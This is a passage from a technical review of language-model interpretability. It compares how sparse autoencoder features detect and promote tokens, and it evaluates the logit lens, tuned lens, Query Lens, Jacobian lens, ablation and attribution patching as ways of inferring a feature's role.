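The low scores in the middle are harder to interpret. They fit the stage at which, according to Lad and colleagues, the model builds features but makes little progress towards a prediction. But the logit lens lists may also explain them. If the tokens in a feature's list have no clear theme, neither score is likely to be high, whatever the feature does. Liu and Deng found that the share of Gemma 2 features whose lists form a coherent cluster of tokens is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

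### Hybrid features

A few features score high on both measures. The table shows three of these hybrids among other examples from Arad and colleagues, all from Gemma 2 2B. The team chose the examples as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common each combination is.

| Layer and feature | Some tokens on its list | Input score | Output score | Text after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, no. 6824 | have, has, been | 0.911 | 0.126 | "I believe the answer been found so far." |
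| 13, no. 9105 | enter, entry, into | 0.778 | 0.387 | Someone goes "into" one room after another |
| 16, no. 731 | exposure, exposed | 0.800 | 0 | Children's breakfasts, with no visible effect |
| 18, no. 6820 | contact, lenses | 0.867 | 0.215 | "lenses" again and again |
| 18, no. 9085 | activism, protest | 0.023 | 0.142 | A movement for peace |
| 19, no. 10015 | profile | 0.023 | 0.734 | Advice about a profile picture |

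Each hybrid makes the model write a word that commonly follows the one it detects, not the detected word itself. The "have" feature produces "been", the "enter" feature produces "into", and the "contact" feature produces "lenses".

To test this on more features, the team used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

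$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

They compared each feature's top listed token with the listed tokens that the model generated under steering. For features with an output score of at least 0.1 and an input score below 0.1, the average PMI was negative. These features tend to make the model write the top token itself, and a word rarely comes right after itself. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had much higher PMI, whether their output scores were high or low. The test covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model because the pairs had to appear in an existing corpus.

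Arad and colleagues conclude that hybrids may be poor choices for steering. The same evidence suggests that many hybrids are really input features. Pushing the "have" feature seems to make the later layers respond as if the model had just read "have", much as pushing the "primary" feature produced "school". But "been" is on the "have" list, so it counts towards the output score, whereas "school" was presumably not on the "primary" list.

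This also helps explain why so few features score high on both measures. To do so, a feature must fire on a word in the list, and pushing it must make the model write a word from that same list. If the push acts like reading the word, the model will write whatever usually comes next, which is rarely the same word again. So the two groups are separate partly because words seldom repeat.

This matters less in late layers, because few layers remain to turn a word into its continuation and a decoder direction acts on the output more directly. A late feature could fire on "hair" and promote "hair", and the scores would show it. The rarity of such features is therefore evidence about the model, though perhaps not surprising in one trained to predict the next word.

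### Cases the scores handle badly

The input score measures whether a feature's strongest inputs match the tokens it promotes, not how well the feature detects something. A feature that fires only on "Paris" and promotes "France" would be an excellent detector of Paris, but its input score would be zero because its list consists of words for France. The zero for the "hair" feature therefore shows only that it fires on something other than words for hair, which could still be a consistent and useful pattern.

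A feature's inputs and effects usually differ in meaning. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called DAFI that describes a feature's inputs and effects separately, tests each description, and revises those that fail. For 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions had different meanings. They illustrate this with a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely".

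Liu and colleagues also use an input score that avoids the problem, because it does not involve the decoder. A language model reads the description of the feature's inputs, then writes a set $P$ of prompts that should activate the feature and a set $B$ of closely related prompts that should not. With $f(x)$ for the feature's activation on prompt $x$ and $\tau$ for a threshold, they compute

$$\text{Act} = \frac{|\{x \in P : f(x) > \tau\}|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{|\{x \in B : f(x) \le \tau\}|}{|B|}$$

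and take the harmonic mean, $2\,\text{Act}\,\text{Bnd}/(\text{Act}+\text{Bnd})$. If the Paris feature fired on 90% of the prompts about Paris and stayed quiet on 80% of those about other French cities, it would score 0.85.

Both of Arad and colleagues' scores work poorly for concepts that have no single token. A feature for sarcasm might fire on a different word in every passage, and amplifying it might change the tone of a paragraph without making any particular next token likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their vocabulary-based methods. The limit could matter most in the middle of the model, where the model builds features from context. Lad and colleagues cite experiments in which interventions on a model's handling of sentiment or truth worked best at that stage. Features with low output scores may therefore still be good for changing what the model writes.

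The output score also measures only a feature's effect on the next token. In a study of rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" that were active on the line break before the second line and influenced the word at its end. A related feature detects the word "green" in ordinary text, but at the line break it can help plan the next line by steering the model towards ending it with "green".

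Broad output features also get low output scores, because the score depends on the single likeliest token. Suppose a "say a capital" feature made the model certain to name a US state capital, with all fifty equally likely. Each would have a probability of 0.02, so the output score would be at most 0.02, even though the feature had determined what kind of word came next.

The scores also don't measure suppression, because the list contains only the tokens a feature promotes most. Suppression neurons are common in the last layers, and Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that fire just before a word such as "Austin" and make it less likely. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence. Such features affect the output but could easily score zero.

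A model may still need a feature that has a low output score. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), researchers set groups of neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing the neurons shared across models had a clear effect, and those in early layers seemed especially important, even though early layers are where Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons that respond to single words. Later layers need information about which words are in the input, even if the neurons that detect those words don't promote them as the next word.

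### Tied embeddings and the neutral prompt

The high input scores in early layers partly depend on Gemma 2's tied embeddings. Suppose an early feature detects "primary" by reading along that token's embedding vector $e$, and its decoder direction is also close to $e$. The logit lens takes the dot product of this direction with the token's unembedding vector $u$. With tied embeddings, $u = e$, so the product is large and "primary" appears near the top of the list. In untied models, *Representational Capacity* found that the two vectors are largely orthogonal. The product would then be close to zero and the list would probably contain unrelated tokens, so the feature would get a much lower input score even though it detected "primary" just as well.

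Using the encoder and embedding instead of the decoder and unembedding should avoid this. Liu and Deng found coherent input tokens this way in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has untied embeddings. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, so their input scores can't be safely used to estimate how many early features in other models detect tokens.

The output score raises a different concern because it rests on one prompt. A feature that promotes "war" after "trade" or "bidding" might do little after "In my experience,". *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) offers some reassurance. It steered Gemma 2 2B from the opening "I think", then repeated the evaluation with "Surprisingly," and found qualitatively similar results. But it did not compute output scores, and both openings are neutral. Intervening on text that activates a feature, as DAFI does,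 is a better way to find out what the feature does in its usual setting.

The output score also uses a steering strength far from normal use. It is always 10, while the best strengths on the team's scale were 1.6 for a feature about crime, 4 for the "profile" feature and 6 for the "activism" feature. At high strengths, the "hair" feature made the model repeat one word. A high score may therefore come from a model whose writing has already broken down, although the score helps predict which features steer well at lower strengths. The score also cannot show how much a feature contributes without amplification.

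### Kinds, depth or separate scales

The evidence can be read in three ways. The first is that input features and output features are natural kinds, meaning that most features belong clearly to one group or the other and the same groups would appear under different tests. The second is that a feature's role changes gradually with depth, and "input" and "output" are names for the ends of a range. The third is that how well a feature detects something and how strongly it affects the output are independent scales, so a feature can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one.

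The plot of the two scores does not distinguish between these readings, because it combines all the layers. Suppose 60% of early features have high input scores and none have high output scores, while late features show the reverse. The combined plot will then have two arms along the axes and an empty corner where both scores would be high, even if the two scores are unrelated within every layer.

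A better test would compare features within a single layer where some features have high input scores and some have high output scores. Suppose 30% of the features have high input scores and 40% have high output scores. If the two scores are independent, about 12% of the features should score high on both. If there are two kinds of feature, almost none should, and the layer should split into two clusters. If depth determines a feature's role, the layer should form one cluster, which shifts from the input side towards the output side in later layers.

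Depth alone does not explain the differences between features. In the published examples from layer 18, the "contact" feature has an input score of 0.867 and the "activism" feature has a score of 0.023. Arad and colleagues also found that selecting features by output score improved steering when they considered only the later layers, so features at similar depths must differ in ways that affect steering. Neither finding shows whether these differences form two clusters or a continuous range.

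The test should also measure the two sides separately, because scoring both from a shared list can make the roles look more opposed than they are. DAFI comes closest to this. Its descriptions scored 91.4% on input and 66.7% on output for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, 20 each from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. The output score measures how well a description accounts for the tokens that an intervention promotes, with a penalty for including tokens that the intervention suppresses. Two-fifths of the features came from layers 18 and 24, where Arad and colleagues' input scores are mostly near zero. The average input score could not have been so high if those features had no describable inputs.

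Late features therefore seem to detect recognisable patterns too, which is evidence against dividing features into two exclusive kinds. But it is not direct evidence that the input and output roles lie on independent scales. DAFI's scores measure the quality of the descriptions, and its output score divides by the total increase in the promoted tokens' logits, so a weak effect can score as well as a strong one. A feature could pass both tests even if one of its roles, input or output, is much more important than the other.

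*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers some support for a sharper division. It examines the individual numbers in a model's activation vectors instead of learned features, and finds that the numbers useful for detecting a concept are almost entirely different from those useful for making the model write about it. But this separates the two jobs only within each concept. A number that helps detect one concept could help make the model write about another, so it need not belong to a general input or output kind.

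The gradient reading has the broadest support of the three. In the neuron studies, Anthropic's transcoder features and Arad and colleagues' scores, token detection occurs mainly in early layers and token promotion mainly in late ones. For prediction neurons, the pattern also holds in untied models. But depth leaves much unexplained, and the case for two natural kinds is weak until someone shows separate clusters within a layer. For now, "input feature" and "output feature" are better understood as descriptions of what a feature mainly does under a particular test.

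## Inferring the role from the weights: the logit lens and its corrections

Arad and colleagues compute both their input and output scores from a feature's logit lens list, so any error in the list affects both scores. The logit lens treats a decoder direction as if it went straight to the unembedding, although most features have many layers between them and the output. Several newer methods estimate what those layers do, and some also trace the encoder direction back to the input.

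### The direct path and all the others

Each attention or MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so a block $R$ turns $h$ into $h + R(h)$. Suppose a feature becomes slightly more active, which changes the stream by a small vector $\delta$. The addition carries $\delta$ past the block, and the block's own output also changes. To a first approximation, its output changes by $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the block's output changes with its input. After the block, the total change is

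$$\delta + J\delta = (I + J)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Every later block contributes another factor of this kind. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, multiply the factors together to get the change in the logits $y$ per unit of a feature's activation $a_i$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = U\,(I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,d_i$$

Here $J_1$ to $J_n$ belong to the $n$ blocks after the feature's layer. The formula leaves out normalisation and follows a single token position. With two later blocks, the product expands to

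$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

The term $I$ is the direct effect, in which the decoder direction reaches the unembedding unchanged. The other terms are indirect effects. In $J_1$ and $J_2$, one block responds to the direction and its response goes to the output. In $J_2J_1$, the second block responds to the first block's response. The logit lens keeps only $I$, so its list is right only if the other terms are small or promote the same tokens.

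The number of terms doubles with each block. The "hair" feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B has three layers after it, or six blocks, so it has 64 terms. The "primary" feature in layer 8 has 17 layers after it and about 17 billion terms. Most of these terms are presumably tiny, but together they can outweigh the direct effect.

To see how, let $p$ be the direction that promotes "primary" and $s$ the direction that promotes "school". Suppose one later block responds to $p$ by removing it and writing $s$ at twice the strength, so that $Jp = -p + 2s$. Then

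$$(I+J)\,p = p - p + 2s = 2s$$

The logit lens would list "primary", but the model would become more likely to write "school". Something like this seems to have happened when Arad and colleagues steered with the "primary" feature.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) gives the same warning about whole model components. If a later attention head reads an MLP block's output and carries it to the prediction, a researcher has to multiply that output by the head's weights before applying the unembedding. Otherwise, the unembedding shows only a side effect of the block, and the interpretation can be "illusory" even if the tokens look plausible.

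Early researchers instead described the problem as a change in how successive layers encode information. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of a model's activations differs more between layers that are further apart. They also found that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

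The plain logit lens is still useful for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that it strongly predicts how well steering will work, despite the mismatch between layers. The direct effect is always part of the total effect, so even an incomplete measure can help a researcher decide where to intervene.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, published in 2023, was the tuned lens. It fits a separate linear map and offset for each layer, trained so that the reading at that layer matches the model's final prediction. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write this family of methods as

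$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(A h + b)\big)$$

where $A$ is the map and $b$ the offset. The logit lens is the special case in which $A = I$ and $b = 0$.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but it doesn't necessarily describe what a direction does more accurately. Its training rewards any map that predicts the final output well, including one that relies on correlations. For example, on the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, at a layer where the model has computed "spider" but not yet "eight", a map that reads "eight" from the activations will do better in training than one that reads "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" in this way.

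The offset $b$ would also cause a problem if the tuned lens were applied to decoder directions, because it would push the same tokens up every feature's list. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that without the offset, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its whole advantage at those depths came from a vector that is the same for every input. Lee and colleagues add that the map is trained on complete activation vectors, in which many features are active at once, so it may not work on the direction of a single feature.

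Training also used to take a lot of compute, because a full map has as many entries as the square of the model's width. Pettyjohn and colleagues replaced the full map with a small correction to the identity, which let them train 482 lenses for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not always those where intervening works best. The division between reading and control therefore appears among a model's components as well as among its features.

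### Pairing each direction with its own matrix

Liu and Deng keep the simplicity of the logit lens but apply it on both sides. They compute two lists of token scores for each feature:

$$\ell^{\text{in}}_i = E\,e_i, \qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_i = U\,\text{norm}(d_i)$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix. The output list is the ordinary logit lens. The input list ranks tokens by how closely their embeddings match the encoder direction. A token near the top should activate the feature, provided that its embedding reaches the feature's layer largely unchanged.

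They then counted the features whose lists form a coherent cluster. A feature qualified if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoffs were the medians from one reference layer, so the percentages below depend on that choice. In Gemma 2 2B, the average share of features with a coherent output list ranged from 50% with looser cutoffs to 10% with stricter ones, but its pattern across layers hardly changed. When a language model rated the lists without being shown their classifications, its ratings mostly matched them.

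In both sizes of Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features had coherent output lists, and these features were most common toward the first and last layers. Coherent input lists were about as common on average and followed a similar pattern across layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has untied embeddings, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent output list, but the share rose to over 50% in the last layer. Coherent input lists were very common in the first layers and had almost disappeared after the first third of the model. The early arm of Gemma's U therefore probably comes from features that recognise tokens, and the late arm from features that predict them.

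Tied embeddings explain why, in Gemma, one list can show both what a feature detects and what it does. But the two lists coincide only if the feature's encoder and decoder directions in the SAE are also aligned. The average cosine similarity between these directions is about 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and Llama's values are well below Gemma's. The comparison covers only two model families, with SAEs from different teams. Training the same SAE on tied and untied versions of one model would separate the effect of tied embeddings from that of the SAEs.

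To check that the output lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng ablated features in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took up to 100 features with coherent lists and ran the model on the text that activated each feature most. They set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top listed token. For comparison, they ablated a control feature that had no coherent list, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction of about the same length. The feature with a coherent list had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features with coherent lists and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

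The controls behind these numbers were weaker than they appear. Each pair used the text where the listed feature was strongest, whereas the control feature only had to be active. The decoder directions were matched in length, but the features' contributions could still differ in size because they also depend on the activations. Both features were also scored on the listed feature's token, so the experiment shows that the list picks out a token the feature affects, but not that other features have little effect of their own.

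A change in a logit also doesn't necessarily change the text. In layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, the median logit change was 1.4, even though features that early mostly seem to recognise tokens. Removing a feature that detects "primary" could lower the logit for "primary" by that much when the word had almost no chance of appearing anyway. A feature can therefore pass the ablation test and still have an output score near zero.

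The Llama results support the concern about applying Arad and colleagues' input score to untied models. The score relies on output lists, which are almost all incoherent in Llama's early layers, so it would be close to zero even for good token detectors. The input lists do identify these detectors.

Even the input list can mislead in Gemma's later layers. The "hair" feature promotes "hair" but does not fire most strongly on that word. "Hair" probably still ranks high on the feature's input list because Gemma's embeddings are tied and its encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned. The feature may be responding to a prediction of "hair" that earlier layers have built from the context. Use of the input list depends on the assumption of a direct path from the embedding to the feature, just as use of the logit lens depends on the assumption of a direct path from the feature to the output.

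### Carrying both directions through the layers

Query Lens replaces both direct paths with estimates of the full computation. For a feature in layer $l$, Lee and colleagues calculate

$$s^{\text{out}}_i = U\Big[\prod_{k>l}(I+J_k)\Big]d_i, \qquad s^{\text{in}}_i = \hat{E}\Big[\prod_{k\le l}(I+J_k)\Big]^{\!\top} e_i$$

The output formula is the product from earlier, which carries the decoder direction forward through the blocks after layer $l$. The input formula carries the encoder direction backward through the blocks up to layer $l$. Each row of the matrix $\hat{E}$ is the difference between a candidate token's embedding and the current token's, scaled to length 1. A high input score means that replacing the current token with that candidate should raise the feature's activation, at least before the SAE applies its threshold.

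The Jacobians depend on the text the model is processing, so Query Lens needs text as well as the weights. The team calculated the Jacobians on 1,024 short passages and found that the token lists barely depended on which passages they used.

Some features that look meaningless under the logit lens become clear under Query Lens. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one feature's logit lens list includes "resil", "Haram" and "biologist", while its Query Lens list includes "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". Readings of the input side improve too. For a feature in the last layer, matching the encoder directly with the embeddings gives "stuff", "grain" and "banks", while carrying the encoder back through the layers gives "food", "grocery" and "famine".

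Lee and colleagues devised an input score and an output score to test each method's list of top 25 tokens. For the input score, they collected at least 20 sentences that activate a feature and counted how many of its most strongly activating tokens were on the list. For the output score, they steered with the feature at several strengths after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They found the 25 tokens whose rank in the model's predictions rose most and counted how many were on the list.

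Each table cell gives the average input score followed by the average output score, in percent. TokenChange, the method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, sets the feature's activation to a fixed value, here 10, and measures which logits change.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with embedding | 7.8 / 4.3 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 1.7 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 4.4 |
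| Logit lens | 11.7 / 12.6 | 2.1 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 8.2 / 12.0 | 2.2 / 5.4 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.1 |
| TokenChange | 31.4 / 12.7 | 10.1 / 9.7 | 9.3 / 8.4 | 14.2 / 8.9 |
| Query Lens, input side | 39.3 / 2.0 | 21.8 / 1.4 | 14.1 / 1.5 | 21.7 / 0.6 |
| Query Lens, output side | 26.4 / 15.2 | 10.3 / 10.6 | 8.6 / 9.3 | 11.7 / 9.4 |

Each side of Query Lens is the best method for its own role in all four models. The input side does very badly on outputs, which is further evidence that what activates a feature and what it promotes have to be described separately. Carrying the encoder back through the layers gives an input score at least five times that of the direct match, while carrying the decoder forward adds only one to five points to the logit lens's output score.

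The list is informative, since chance would give an output score of about 0.05%. But even the best score, 15.2%, means that the list contains fewer than four of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most.

The linear approximation only partly explains the poor results. TokenChange does no better, even though it runs the real model with the feature fixed at a high value. What a feature promotes in one set of texts is evidently a limited guide to what it promotes in another. A high score is also hard to achieve because the score is based on changes in rank, so a token that climbs from 100,000th place to 50,000th counts for far more than one that climbs from tenth to first. A list based on changes in logits would not match that ranking even if it measured those changes perfectly.

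How much the correction helps depends on depth. Lee and colleagues also compared the logit lens on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, with the full product and with a shorter version, $I + \sum_k J_k$. The shorter version includes each block's response to the feature but not the blocks' responses to one another. The scores are again the percentage of promoted tokens on each list.

| Layer | Logit lens | Shorter version | Full product | Relative variance of full product |
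|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 0.20 |

The plain logit lens works best near the output, where the direct effect dominates and the extra terms mostly add noise. It reveals almost nothing far from the output, where the indirect effects matter most.

The last column measures how much a feature's estimated effect varies with the text. A value of 0 would mean that the effect is the same everywhere. At layer 7, the value of 0.89 means that the average effect accounts for only about 11% of the effects' mean squared size. Such an early feature hardly has a single set of tokens that it promotes, since most of its effect depends on what else the model is processing. The low output scores of early features are therefore partly due to this variation, not only to a weak method.

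### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens deals with this variation by averaging over it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, developed it to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \underset{t \le u}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_u$ is the final stream at position $u$. The fraction is the rate at which the final stream changes with the earlier one. The mean covers all starting positions, all positions from there on, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the lens replaces the remaining layers with this matrix:

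$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens corresponds to $J_\ell = I$. For a feature, the equivalent scores are $U J_\ell d_i$. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions by ranking tokens by these scores. It also reads them by rebuilding each direction from a few of the lens's token vectors, which are the rows of $U J_\ell$.

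In a single prompt, a direction's effect combines its general tendency to promote certain tokens with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many contexts nearly removes the prompt-specific effects and leaves the general tendency. For example, strengthening a direction that represents "spider" makes "eight" more likely when the prompt asks how many legs the animal has, because the model uses the concept to look up a number. In another prompt it might promote "silk" or "venom". Suppose the direction also raises the logit for "spider" by 1 in every context, and raises "eight" by 3 in one context out of a hundred. The averages are then 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for "eight".

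Including later positions also captures delayed effects that a next-token measure misses, such as those of the "rabbit" planning features that Lindsey and colleagues found.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compared the three lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an unstated concept on the way to its answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than the others on all six kinds of prompt, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unstated concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions did. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

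That reversal may explain why attempts to reproduce the results disagree. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and concluded that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens work, but that the Jacobian lens works better. A forum post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, found the Jacobian lens worse at all 11 layers it tested. The post appears to have measured how well each lens predicts the next token, a task the Jacobian lens also did badly on in Anthropic's own tests. It also used GPT-2, which is a very small and old model.

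These experiments read whole activations or intervened along the directions for chosen tokens, so they didn't test whether the lens predicts the effects of individual SAE features. The closest evidence comes from the Query Lens study, where accounting for later layers helped most with features in early and middle layers.

Computing the matrix takes a moderate amount of compute. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, each passage takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. For Gemma 2 2B, that is 2,304 backward passes per passage, or 2.3 million for 1,000 passages. But Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that ten passages were enough to beat the other two lenses. Once the matrix is computed, reading a feature takes only a few matrix multiplications.

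### What survives the averaging

An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions come through the average strongly. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the lens's response is the product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

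The first, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how similar the effect is across later tokens ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). In four open models, the directions that the Jacobian lens favours scored higher than random ones on all three.

A feature can therefore have a strong effect in every context and still get a weak reading. For example, a negation feature might promote "no" after some questions and "yes" after others, and these effects would largely cancel out in the average. The feature would change what the model writes, but it would have no fixed list of tokens. The same is true of features that affect which word class comes next, since the word class changes with every token.

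Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the lens to ordinary regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final stream, over the current and later positions, that follows an activation $h$. If activations had a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}\big(f(h),h\big)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average causal effect, and the right side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. Under this condition, a lens based on interventions and one based on correlations would be identical. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues also calculate the error this introduces. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both this error and the error from replacing a curved function with a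 straight line are largest in the early layers. This fits Anthropic's observation that the lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of a model.

The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, but Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one just after it, and others involve a few positions with unusually wide influence. Keeping only the most influential 10 to 20% of positions improved the lens. In practice, the lens mostly measures how a direction affects the next few tokens, along with a few longer-range effects.

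The result also depends on the text used to build the lens, so a "general disposition" to say a word is general only across that kind of text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) built Jacobian lenses for the model Ministral-3-8B from English text and from Chinese text, then applied them to the same activations. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while two lenses built from the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. The English and Chinese lenses may often disagree on the wording and not the concept, because at one layer the same component of the unembedding contributed most to both top tokens for up to 78% of prompts.

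*U-Space* (2026) describes another correction, the R-Lens, which changes how errors build up in the backward pass and gives cleaner readings in early layers. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) runs the selected activation through the model's actual remaining layers instead of a linear approximation of them. It blocks attention to other positions so that the rest of the prompt cannot affect the reading. In most of the models tested, iLens recovered more concepts than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, often at earlier layers. The later layers can therefore extract some information that linear methods miss. However, like the Jacobian lens, iLens was tested on whole activations, not on the directions of single features.

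All the vocabulary-based methods are also limited to single tokens, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give the example of "photosynthesis", which their lens shows only as the fragment "phot".

### Which method for which feature

| Method | What it needs | Side it describes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Decoder and unembedding weights | Output, direct effect only | Early features, and any feature that acts mainly through later layers |
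| Encoder with embedding | Encoder and embedding weights | Input, direct path only | Late features, which read what earlier layers have computed |
| Tuned lens | A map for each layer, trained to match the model's predictions | Output | Single features, and concepts on the way to an answer |
| Query Lens | Gradients on sample text | Input and output | Inputs of late features and outputs of early ones; worse than the logit lens near the output |
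| Jacobian lens | Gradients on sample text, averaged once per layer | Output, including later tokens | The first third of the model, and effects that change with context |

For a feature in the last few layers, the logit lens takes little compute and is hard to beat for describing the feature's effect on the output. For earlier features, Query Lens and the Jacobian lens are better choices, and only Query Lens also traces the input. In a model with untied embeddings, matching the encoder with the embedding is a quick way to find early features that detect tokens.

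All five methods rank tokens using either a small change in activation or a fixed linear map, but steering often makes a large change. For example, a good forward-carried list for the "primary" feature ought to include "school", so a researcher would know not to expect text about primary elections. But only an experiment on the running model would show that it writes "school" repeatedly at one steering strength and is unaffected by the feature at a lower one.

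## Measuring the role by ablation, steering and attribution

Experiments on the running model can tell us three different things about a feature. Ablation shows whether the model's output on a given text depends on the feature. Steering shows what effects the feature can have when a researcher changes its activation. Attribution estimates how much the feature contributed to one particular output.

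A feature can have an effect in one of these tests and none in another. The "hair" feature of Gemma 2 2B presumably has zero activation on a text about tax law, so ablating it there changes nothing and its attribution is also zero. Steering with it could still make the model write about hair. Ablating early-layer features, by contrast, often has a measurable effect even though their output scores are near zero.

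### Attribution as an estimate of ablation

Ablation takes an extra run of the model for every feature tested. Attribution estimates the results for all features at once, and its formula follows from the definition of ablation. Let $m$ be some measure of the output, such as the logit of one token, and let $m(a_i)$ be its value when feature $i$ has activation $a_i$. Ablation measures $m(a_i) - m(0)$. The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_i$ is the slope of $m$ at the current activation. If $m$ continued in a straight line with that slope all the way down to zero, then

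$$m(0) \approx m(a_i) - a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m(a_i) - m(0) \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The last expression is activation-times-gradient attribution. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation raises the logit by 0.5, its attribution is 2, and ablating it should lower the logit by about 2.

An active feature contributes $a_i d_i$ to the activation vector $x$, so the chain rule gives

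$$a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = a_i\,(d_i\cdot\nabla_x m)$$

The first factor comes from the feature's reading side, and the second comes from its writing side and how later layers use its output. A single backward pass gives $\nabla_x m$, and each feature then needs only one dot product. This gradient is specific to one prompt, whereas the Jacobian lens averages over many texts.

If the push is small, steering depends on the same slope, because raising the activation by $\varepsilon$ changes $m$ by about $\varepsilon\,(d_i\cdot\nabla_x m)$. The researcher chooses $\varepsilon$, whereas attribution uses the activation the model produced.

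### Sparse feature circuits

Zero is not the only value a researcher can put in place of an activation. In activation patching, the replacement is the value that the same feature takes on a contrasting prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", with $m$ as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run the model on the first prompt with one feature's activation taken from the second, and measure

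$$\text{IE} = m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}})$$

They call this the indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis for the part of the input's effect that passes through the feature. It includes every route from the feature to the output, so it covers both direct and indirect effects in the logit lens literature's sense.

Attribution patching estimates this quantity with the same straight-line assumption:

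$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}}(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

With $a_{\text{patch}} = 0$, it becomes the earlier formula with a minus sign, because it gives the change that ablation causes and not the contribution that ablation removes. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most SAE features. The exceptions were the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where the estimates were too low. They therefore switched to integrated gradients, which averages the slope over $N$ points on the way from one activation to the other:
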